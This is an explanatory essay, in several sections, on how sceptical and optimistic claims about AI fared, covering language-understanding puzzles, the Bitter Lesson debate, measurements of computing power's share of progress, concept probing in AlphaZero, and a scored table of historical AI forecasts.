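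Language models now have little trouble with the original sentences, but in 2025 they still had trouble with altered versions of other well-known puzzles. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York rewrote the riddle to state that the surgeon was the boy's father, and some leading models still answered that she was his mother. As in a Winograd schema, changing a few words should have changed the answer, but these models gave the answer to the familiar version.

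### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU*, a July 2020 conference paper, that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning", however much text it is given. They asked readers to imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

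This works for a while. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can get away with vague praise. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

In an appendix, Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with a request for help against a bear and with the words "Three plus five equals". It failed at both, and they argued that the sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning a language model trained only on text. This claim about performance was out of date before the conference took place. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and with some worked examples in its prompt it solved every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test. It could also produce sensible advice about bears. Later models still made mistakes with very long numbers when they answered without writing out the steps.

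*To Dissect an Octopus* points out that the bear example was "illustrative, not diagnostic". Bender and Koller used it to explain why form does not contain meaning, not as a decisive test. On this reading, their claim was about understanding, so a good answer about bears can't refute it, but the octopus's failure can't support it either. Much of the story's force comes from how little the octopus has read. It has seen only the small talk of two people who never discussed bears, whereas GPT-3's training text included many accounts of bears and of what people do with sticks. The octopus lacks both text and experience, but only the lack of experience is relevant to Bender and Koller's thesis.

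The most recent models are a poor test of that thesis because companies also train them on images, human ratings and the results of running code.

### Failed prompts and a pushed table

In January 2020 Gary Marcus published a list of prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. In one, a person puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In another, someone has left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not picked them up, and GPT-2 placed the clothes at the person's mother's house. Marcus took such answers as evidence that predicting words does not lead to understanding and that the field needed a different approach.

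Two years later, in *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried the same prompts on an advanced version of GPT-3. Of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, it got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. He also tried a similar question each time to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports a newer version's answers to 80 questions, most of which an earlier version of GPT-3 had answered in 2020. The newer version gave fewer bizarre answers and strayed less from the subject, and its errors were subtler.

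Later models handled Marcus's examples correctly, but he had also argued that such models are unreliable. Correct answers to a fixed list of prompts cannot refute that claim, because a critic can always look for new failures. The claim can be tested only as a rate, such as the share of new questions that a model gets wrong. By that measure, the models improved a great deal but did not become fully reliable.

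Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, offered a more principled example in a podcast interview in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By early 2023 ChatGPT was answering the question correctly. Its training text may have described objects on moving tables, or the model may have inferred the answer from sentences about trays, carts and tablecloths. Either way, LeCun, like Bar-Hillel, had underestimated how much about everyday physics a machine could learn from text.

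LeCun still makes the general claim. He told Gamble in an interview in *AI for the Real World* that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. A small child has taken in roughly as much raw information through vision as the largest language models get from text, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read.

Some evidence for this comes from video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), a group that includes LeCun, used a test that psychologists developed for babies. Researchers show a model one physically possible video and one impossible one, for instance one in which an object vanishes behind a screen, and check whether the impossible one surprises it more. Models that had learned to predict missing parts of videos as an abstract summary, rather than pixel by pixel, could tell the two apart. Language models that also accept video were closer to chance. So answering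 a question about a table and following a table on film were still different abilities in early 2025. But the successful models, like language models, learned from data by prediction, with no physics built in. The result favours LeCun's view about which data to use, but it does not support the view that learning from data can't supply common sense.

### Chomsky's two claims

Noam Chomsky has argued against statistical accounts of language since 1957. He made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and observed that neither it nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English. He thought a statistical model would therefore rule out both equally, although only the first is grammatical. This is true of a model that only counts the word sequences in its training text, but in 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple model that also grouped words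 into classes. Under that model, the first sentence was about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull returned to the subject in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay from March 2023. In the part about performance, they wrote that machine learning systems' predictions "will always be superficial and dubious", and suggested that such a system might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to". The sentence means that nobody can talk to John, but a program might conclude, by analogy with simpler sentences, that John won't talk to anyone. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT that week, and it explained the meaning correctly.

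Their better argument is about explanation. Linguists want to know why children acquire the grammars they do. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, children say "Is the man who is tall happy?" They move the second "is", although moving the first would be a simpler rule and would work for most of the short questions they hear. No known human language has rules that depend on counting words from the start of a sentence. Chomsky attributes this to an inborn capacity that permits some grammars and excludes others. He and his co-authors held that language models can learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones. If so, the models can't explain why human languages take one form and not another, however well they write, because they could have learned any other form as easily.

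A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, and GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 times as many. A machine that needs that much text to learn grammar may well be learning it differently from a child.

None of this implies that a model will translate or converse badly, so good translations don't refute it. But researchers can test whether models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on English and on altered forms of it. One alteration moved a verb's ending a fixed number of words later, a rule that requires counting. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the altered forms. In 2025 Imry Ziv and colleagues repeated the comparison with more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned both versions equally well. The later result favours Chomsky, at least for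 small models of that type.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter kept testing language programs after his email about the Winograd schemas. In 2018 he gave Google Translate a sentence about a couple who have "his car and her car". French uses *sa* for both, because the possessive agrees with the gender of the noun *voiture* and not with the owner, so a translator has to add something to keep the contrast. The program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", and Hofstadter took this as a sign that it processed words without understanding them.

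In June 2022 Hofstadter reported that GPT-3, when asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, had given a time of 18 hours and 33 minutes. He found a "mind-boggling hollowness" beneath its surface. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense*, compares the model to a student who doesn't understand an exam question but assumes the teacher expects an answer. GPT-3 also continued whatever text it was given, so one silly answer made the next more likely. Hofstadter's questions therefore measured how the model interpreted its task as well as whether it could recognise nonsense.

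A year later, in the summer of 2023, Hofstadter told an interviewer how it felt "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had always thought that machines could match human intelligence in principle, but that this was too far off to worry about. Now he feared that humanity would soon be "eclipsed and left in the dust". He had also believed that deep thinking could not come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, as they do in a language model while it computes each word. He still couldn't see how it did, which he said "just shows that I'm naive".

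Hofstadter's reversal counts for something because he had studied the question for over forty years and disliked the answer. But it is not independent evidence about how the models work, since he was reacting to the same performance everyone else could see. He also did not come to admire what the models wrote. That July he published an article in *The Atlantic* about an essay GPT-4 had composed in his voice, on why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He found the essay vague, pompous and quite unlike his own account.

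## How much of the success came from computing power, and did it produce understanding?

The systems that succeeded at chess, Go, protein structure and language used different methods, but all used far more computing power than their predecessors. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known attempt to turn this into a rule. It describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further gains. Then someone succeeds with the opposite approach, using much more computation for search or learning.

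Sutton's explanation is that computing power has rapidly become cheaper. If the amount available were fixed, adding knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program, but it stays fixed only for about as long as one research project. Besides chess and Go, he cites speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where trained networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

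In an older case, simple counting, which takes little computing power, also outperformed expert knowledge. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, which compared ways of indexing documents. Automatic indexing, based only on the words in each document, did better than indexing by experts. The researchers wrote that such results "seem to offend against every canon on which we were trained as librarians".

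Sutton's thesis is wider than a defence of brute force because it covers learning as well as search. AlphaZero therefore supports it, despite searching far less than Stockfish. David Fotland could be right that brute force is worthless in Go without contradicting Sutton. Sutton rejects the idea that people have to supply the knowledge. He wants programs "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

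### Where the human ideas went

Six days later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. People designed it to apply the same small detectors at every point of a picture, so what it learns about cats in one corner also works in the others. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the training procedure and label the pictures, and he called it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out.

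Researchers at Google tested something close to his example in 2020. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and has to learn most of the relations between them. With about a million training pictures it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but with 300 million it matched or beat the best of them and took less computation to train. This supports Sutton, although the result depended on a huge collection of labelled pictures, and Brooks said such collections were one of the places where the human work had gone.

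The two men agree more than the titles of their pieces suggest, since Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few things worth building in. A programmer who tells a chess program that rooks belong on open files contributes knowledge about chess, while someone who designs a better network contributes knowledge about learning, which may be useful in many fields. Researchers invented the transformer for translation in 2017, and others have since used versions of it for pictures, proteins and Go. An article on the economics website Econlib similarly concludes that human insight has shifted from encoding intelligence to "shaping, constraining, and steering" systems that learn. Sutton can accept this, but it means his lesson doesn't support the view that computation made ideas unnecessary.

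Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about neural networks, objects that the essay calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective without setting a date, so it could mean in five years or in a hundred. He guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, and a rough calculation supports him. AlphaZero generated its chess training games in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. Deep Blue's main computer managed about 11 billion operations a second. It would have needed some 10,000 years for the same work, even if Google's processors ran at only a quarter of their top speed, so a team that wanted to beat Kasparov in 1997 was right to hire grandmasters.

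Nielsen also points to subjects where built-in knowledge still helps. Some problems in particle physics are nearly impossible for a neural network unless its designers build in the symmetries of the equations. Better algorithms have contributed far more than faster hardware to factoring large whole numbers. He quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggested that the bitter lesson applies mostly where knowledge of a subject is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would explain why the lesson holds so well for language. Proteins are a mixed case, because AlphaFold 2 had a good deal of geometry built in but its 2024 successor dropped part of it.

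### Measuring the share of computing power

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure how much computing power contributed to success in five fields. For each field, they plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
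|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73% to 94% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The middle column is the more useful one because it shows that, in every field, steady gains require repeatedly multiplying the computing power. The chess figure comes to about 73 rating points for each doubling, close to the 77 implied by Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle.

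The last column, "variation explained", measures how closely the points lie to the line. In chess, computing power typically predicts a program's rating to within about 180 points, and in Go only to within about 400. The column does not show that computing power caused 88% of the progress in chess and ideas caused 12%, because the programs with more computing power were mostly the later ones, which also had better algorithms. In the chess data, the year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so anything else that improved steadily over those years would also have seemed to explain most of the progress. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they credit computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

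Engineers test directly whether more computing power improves performance, for instance by letting a weather model run for two hours instead of one, and companies would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that made no difference. This shows that computing power helps, but not how much of the total gain it produced. For chess, one study found that modern software reached Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994, so better software alone would have been enough to catch the champion. Older programs also became much stronger on modern machines, though nobody had improved them. The protein figure deserves little weight, because only five of about 200 publications gave usable data.

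Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) had divided the gains more evenly between hardware and algorithms. It covered chess and Go, factoring, logic puzzles, scheduling and similar planning problems, physics simulation, and machine learning. The gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. The data were noisy, but Grace tried to separate the two contributions, whereas the line fitted by Thompson and colleagues also attributes to computing power the effects of whatever improved alongside it.

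### Why the shares don't add up

Even with perfect data, the share of progress due to computing power would not always have one correct value, because many algorithms help more as the computation grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts is a network that uses only some of its parts for each word. Suppose this design cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵, and someone adopts it while moving from the smaller run to the larger. We can correctly count either change first, but the design's share of the total gain depends on the order. On a logarithmic scale, its share is under 1% if we count the design first (a factor of 1.1) and about 11% if we count the hardware first (a factor of 4).

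Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to try their ideas out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

With the same researchers and ten times the computing power for experiments, progress is about 2.8 times as fast. Someone separating the contributions of algorithms and hardware would count all of this progress under algorithms, although the extra progress came from hardware. The exponents behind the 2.8 figure are one researcher's estimate, but this problem of attribution doesn't depend on their exact values.

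Training data, which is neither hardware nor algorithm, also contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on every combination of a public design and a public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of about 12, while the newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn against concluding that the designs mattered less, because their main benefit was to make much larger training runs possible without breakdowns, which a small experiment can't show. Careful selection of text may also help large models less than small ones. The result still matters for Sutton's thesis because people wrote most of that text, so a language model largely learns what they had already discovered.

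Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. Kaplan has seen figures that outsiders have not. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Yet Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as one would expect if better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power.

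Kaplan's figures also show that apparent progress depends on the measure used. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. Such gains can come from a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This stage also uses computation, so the example distinguishes two kinds of training but doesn't show how much of the gain came from ideas rather than hardware.

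### Training longer or searching longer

In 2021 Andy Jones measured how far computation during training can replace computation per move in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained many programs like AlphaZero on small boards and varied both the length of their training and the amount of search per move. For a given strength of play, ten times as much training computation let him cut the computation per move by a factor of about 15, until the programs did no search at all.

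This gives a rule for dividing computation between training and search. Suppose training takes 1 unit of computation and all later games together take R units. Training ten times as much adds 9 units and saves 14/15 of R, so it reduces the total once R is above about 9.6. A player that will play millions of games should therefore train more, while one that will face a single opponent should rely on search.

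A Hex program that moves almost instantly can be as strong as one that calculates for a long time, and a developer can trade training for search at a known rate. This makes the old contrast between calculation and intuition look less absolute. But the trade has limits that may not show up on small boards. The Go program KataGo still had a weakness left by its training even when it searched ten million positions per move.

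Language models now make a similar trade by writing out longer reasoning before they answer. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computation per task used in their training from models that keep improving beyond it. The second kind is newer and harder to test, because with enough computation a model may be able to do things its developers never saw it do.

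### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, so whatever it knows about the game came from computation. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind, with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, investigated what that was in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They used a method called probing:

1. Choose a concept that a program can calculate, such as whether a player has both bishops, or Stockfish's score for the safety of the king.
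2. Show the network many positions from human games and record its internal values at each layer.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum of those values that predicts the concept, and test it on other positions.
4. Repeat this for copies of the network saved at different points in its training.

At the start of training, most human concepts are hard to read from the network's internal values. Later, many can be read quite accurately, and a lot of them appear within the same fairly short period. The relative worth of the pieces appears early, followed by subtler concepts such as king safety and mobility. McGrath and colleagues also worked out what each piece was worth to the network by comparing its evaluations of positions with different pieces. The results settled near the traditional values, which Shannon also used in his 1950 formula.

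A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. The probe may also pick up something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself. Probing can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

Lisa Schut and colleagues, also at DeepMind, then looked for concepts that people did not have. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines from the same position, and searched for patterns in the network's internal values that distinguished the two. They kept only patterns that could be taught and that human games did not already express well. To test whether a pattern could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of it and checked whether that version improved on new positions.

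Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's chosen moves in those positions and the lines it had calculated, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new positions based on the same concepts, and all four did better than they had the first time. The study had only four players, few puzzles and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from getting used to the kind of moves AlphaZero tends to choose. But the result at least suggests that AlphaZero had learned more than a table of memorised positions, and that part of what it had learned was general enough for an expert to pick up from examples and apply elsewhere.

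### Knowledge with holes in it

Other systems have done well without a sound model of their subject. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported training a language model on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model almost always gave a valid route, but the map the team reconstructed from its answers contained streets that don't exist, some crossing others at impossible angles. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to 67%, although a driver with a correct map would have taken a detour.

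Brooks had given a similar case from vision, in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made a network classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, partly because they know that stop signs are red. The ring attacks on KataGo are the clearest example of this kind of failure in games.

The results for AlphaZero are compatible with those for KataGo and the taxi model. McGrath and Schut looked for knowledge in the kinds of chess positions that arise in good games, which the network had practiced extensively in training. Vafa and the people who attacked KataGo deliberately tested unfamiliar cases. If understanding means having a compact model that transfers to new cases, AlphaZero understands a good deal of chess, while the taxi model understands much less of New York than its scores imply, so a high score alone isn't enough to show that a system has this kind of understanding.

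More computation may reduce such failures without making them easy to foresee. In a January 2026 paper summarised by Econlib, the economist Joshua Gans models a system's knowledge as points on a line with gaps between them. Scale adds points and shrinks the average gap, but the gaps remain uneven, and users run into the large ones more often than the average suggests. If one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9, the average width is 5. But a question that falls at random will land in the wider gap nine times out of ten, so the gaps that questions land in average 8.2 units. This is a mathematical model, not a measurement, but it offers one reason why a system can improve on every benchmark and still surprise its users.

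### Did neural networks vindicate Dreyfus?

Some of Hubert Dreyfus's admirers think neural networks proved him right. AlphaGo's policy network resembles his account of how a chess player "zeroes in" before calculating. Programs that relied on hand-written rules and facts mostly failed at the tasks he called non-formal. Pothos and Widdows observe that today's chatbots contain none of the parsers, logical forms or knowledge representations that researchers worked on for decades. They also recall that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, expected research on neural networks to fade as other ideas took over. Papert, who had ridiculed Dreyfus a year earlier, was wrong about which approach had a future.

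Hubert Dreyfus's defenders can answer the objection that these networks still run on digital computers by citing a distinction he drew in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He accepted that a digital computer could in principle solve the equations that describe a brain as a physical object, which is different from following rules about the things the brain thinks about. He thought that solving those equations would take an impossible amount of computation. A network's individual numbers, like those in a brain simulation, do not stand for facts, so one might group networks with simulations rather than with rule-following programs. This supports his criticism of rules but not his forecast, because the networks that play Go and translate are far simpler than a simulated brain, and ordinary engineering was enough to build them.

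The chess studies are evidence against his premise that a learner must already know what is essential. Nobody programmed AlphaZero to treat material or king safety as important, but its network developed concepts close to both.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, welcomed the revival of neural networks in a 1988 essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared much of our make-up, perhaps including a body, needs and a place in a culture. Language models have no body and have still learned to interpret ordinary speech in context, which Dreyfus had once thought intractable for digital computers. The taxi model and the misread stop sign fit the brothers' doubt better, since in both cases a network generalised from its examples in a way no person would have.

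## Is the record as one-sided as it looks?

Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, Hut and LeCun all said that computers could not do something, or would not for a very long time, and computers later did it. This list is weaker evidence against the next person who says "never" than it looks, because the way people find and remember such cases could produce a similar list even if most sceptical claims were sound.

### How people choose the cases

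A claim that a machine will never do something is settled only if a machine does it. Suppose sceptics make 20 such claims. Whether machines disprove two of them or 19, 100% of the settled claims will have failed, so that failure rate doesn't measure how good the sceptics' judgement was.

By contrast, a claim that machines will do something one day is hard to prove false because it has no deadline. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Marvin Minsky's 1961 statement that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This forecast did have a deadline, but Minsky said only that machines "may" surpass us, so it was not false even when he died in 2016.

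People are also more likely to write the history of a task if programs eventually succeeded at it. Writers return to chess and Go because each story ends with a famous match, and few write about a task at which programs failed in 1975 and still fail. Fixing the list of tasks in advance avoids this problem because the failures then count too, as with the open problems that OpenAI posed to its model in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is unusually good evidence for the same reason, since people had named it beforehand. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that, after earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easier for it.

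People also repeat striking failures without much checking. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) opens its discussion of predictions with a Boeing engineer's remark that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than one that held ten people, but gives neither the engineer's name nor a source. Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess did have a source, but his critics treated it as a forecast when it was a description.

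Optimists have also had doubtful quotations attributed to them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Muehlhauser found that Minsky denied saying it, and that a colleague called many of the article's quotations imaginary or out of context. The journalist also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

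Muehlhauser is less convincing about Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". That forecast failed. Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it milder, because Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people would have a comparative advantage somewhere even if machines did every job better, so the forecast was about as bold as it sounds.

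### The claims and their verdicts

The table puts sceptical claims first and optimistic ones after them. "Another method" means learning from data in every row where it appears.

| Who and when | Claim | Kind | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1962 | Machine translation will never approach qualified translators | Performance | None | Held for decades, then failed by another method, by 2024 |
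| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers will manage chess, Go and harder proofs only to a small extent | Performance | None | Held for decades, then failed: chess by search in 1997, Go (2016) and proofs (2020s) by another method |
| Levy, 1968 | No program will beat me at chess | Performance | 1978 | Right; one did in 1989 |
| Levinthal, 1969 | Random search cannot find a protein's shape | Method | None | Still standing |
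| Pierce, 1969 | General speech recognition needs a native speaker's intelligence | Method | None | Held for decades, then failed by another method, 2016 |
| McCarthy, 1974 | Better tree search alone will not reach master-level chess | Method | None | Failed by search, 1983 |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | A program that beats everyone at chess will be generally intelligent | Performance | None | Failed by search, 1997 |
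| Kasparov, 1988 | No computer will beat a grandmaster | Performance | 2000 | Failed by search, 1988 |
| Schaeffer, 1991 | Existing methods will not beat the chess champion | Method | "A long time" | Failed by search, 1997 |
| Hut, 1997 | Computers may need a hundred years to win at Go | Performance | About 2097 | Failed by another method, 2016 |
| Fotland, 1997 | Brute force is worthless for Go | Method | None | Still standing |
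| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Training on form alone cannot teach meaning | Understanding | None | Too vague to test |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text will never teach a model what happens on a pushed table | Method | None | Failed by another method, 2023 |
| Tao, 2024 | The hardest FrontierMath problems will resist AI | Performance | "Several years at least" | Largely failed by another method, 2025 |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be chess champion | Performance | 1967 | Failed; 30 years late |
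| Simon, 1957 | A computer will prove an important new theorem | Performance | 1967 | Failed; 29 years late |
| Gelernter, 1960 | Machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory | Performance | 1963 | Failed; about 60 years late |
| McCarthy, 1968 | A program will beat Levy | Performance | 1978 | Failed; 11 years late |
| Levy, 1986 | A program will catch the chess champion | Performance | 1994 | Failed; three years late |
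| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | A machine will beat the chess champion | Performance | 1992 | Failed; five years late |
| Marsland, 1991 | The champion will lose a 12-game match | Performance | 2016 | Right in substance; he lost a six-game match in 1997 |
| Hsu, 2007 | Brute force will win at Go | Performance and method | 2017 | Right about the date, wrong about the method |

The four dated optimistic claims from before 1970 all failed, and the one dated sceptical claim was right, though Levy and McCarthy were on two sides of the same bet. To see how useful caution was, imagine someone in 1965 who answers "not within 20 years" to every question about what computers will do. The table contains nine suitable tasks, with the years in which machines managed them:

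- master-level chess (1983)
- beating a grandmaster (1988)
- beating Levy (1989)
- an important new theorem (1996)
- beating the chess champion (1997)
- winning at Go (2016)
- transcribing speech like a professional (2016)
- general theorems in number theory (2020s)
- translating like a professional (2024)

The forecaster is right about eight of the nine. "Not within 40 years" would have been right about only four, and "never" about none. The choice of tasks makes this forecaster look worse than he was, because machines eventually managed all nine, and adding tasks they still can't do would only raise his score. (Adding easy tasks that programs mastered by 1970 would lower it.)

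The same rule includes no way to tell when to drop it. Someone who repeated "not within 20 years" about Go every year from 1965 would have been right 31 times in a row, until 1995, and then wrong every year until the machine won. Go programs were still weak in 1996 and gave no sign of the change, so a long run of correct cautious predictions was weak evidence that the next one would be correct.

### Experts, outsiders and dates

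The people in the table are famous and may not be typical forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection, which researchers had gathered by searching literature published since 1950. It held 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a usable date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Most plain "never" claims are not among the 95, because they have no date to compare.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. Expert dates were often fifty years apart and looked no different from those of journalists and amateurs. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55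 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

The popularity of the 16-to-25-year range suggests that people were choosing dates near enough to matter but too far off to be proved wrong soon. That doesn't show the recent dates were wrong, since a date chosen for a bad reason can still turn out to be right. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts from a related collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

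Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor performance to a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career. They also distinguish "grind", where more work brings steady progress, from insight, which is much harder to schedule. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and its age suggested to them that it probably wouldn't be solved soon. That was reasonable in 2012, and the proof took another fourteen years.

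Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared Dreyfus with the planners of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The planners, including McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, proposed that ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as using language, forming concepts or having machines improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues consider the proposal careful. It broke the problem into parts, recognised that exhaustive search was inefficient, and came from people who had built machines or worked on the theory behind them. Dreyfus had no such background. Sensible tests of expertise would have favoured the Dartmouth planners, but Dreyfus's predictions proved more accurate because he foresaw that progress would stall and that ambiguity and context would cause trouble.

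Two cases can't show that outsiders beat experts, and Armstrong and colleagues say that most outsiders' predictions are wrong. Their praise for Dreyfus also depends on when they wrote it. In 2014 they counted it against him that computers could win at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could translate most passages understandably. Computers have since won at Go, translated at a professional level and done research mathematics. Dreyfus's predictions were reliable for about thirty years on chess and fifty on the rest, but not after that.

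Muehlhauser also judges Dreyfus's criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", though he admits he read them with hindsight. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one that follows hand-written rules. Read that way, the forecast is only about the limits of hand-written rules, and it would still hold for Go and translation but not for chess. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's own conclusion that in the long run people should think of non-digital machines.

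The early optimists were less representative than their fame suggests. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. Nearly three quarters correctly expected it to take more than 20 years. Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but in 1963 he said machines that could take over were "a long way in the future". He had also suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a computer in which no single part has a describable job but groups of parts do. This is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks run as software on ordinary chips.

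Optimists also pushed back their predicted dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would start an explosive growth in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his earlier date.

### What researchers said in 2016 and 2019

Later surveys asked about specific tasks, which makes their predictions easier to score. In 2016, machine learning researchers estimated when each of 32 milestones would be feasible, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) checked their estimates after six and a half years. The researchers had expected about nine milestones to be reached by then, and he judged that ten had been.

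He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no). Zero is perfect, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.26 if their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if their dates had been two-thirds as far away.

So the researchers judged the general speed of progress well, but they were worse at judging which tasks would come first than the score suggests. Giving every milestone the same probability, 10 in 32 or 31%, would also have scored 0.21, though that would have required knowing the total beforehand. Levermore's way of rounding probabilities down also counts somewhat against the researchers. When he shuffled their dates among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, so the order they gave did contain some information.

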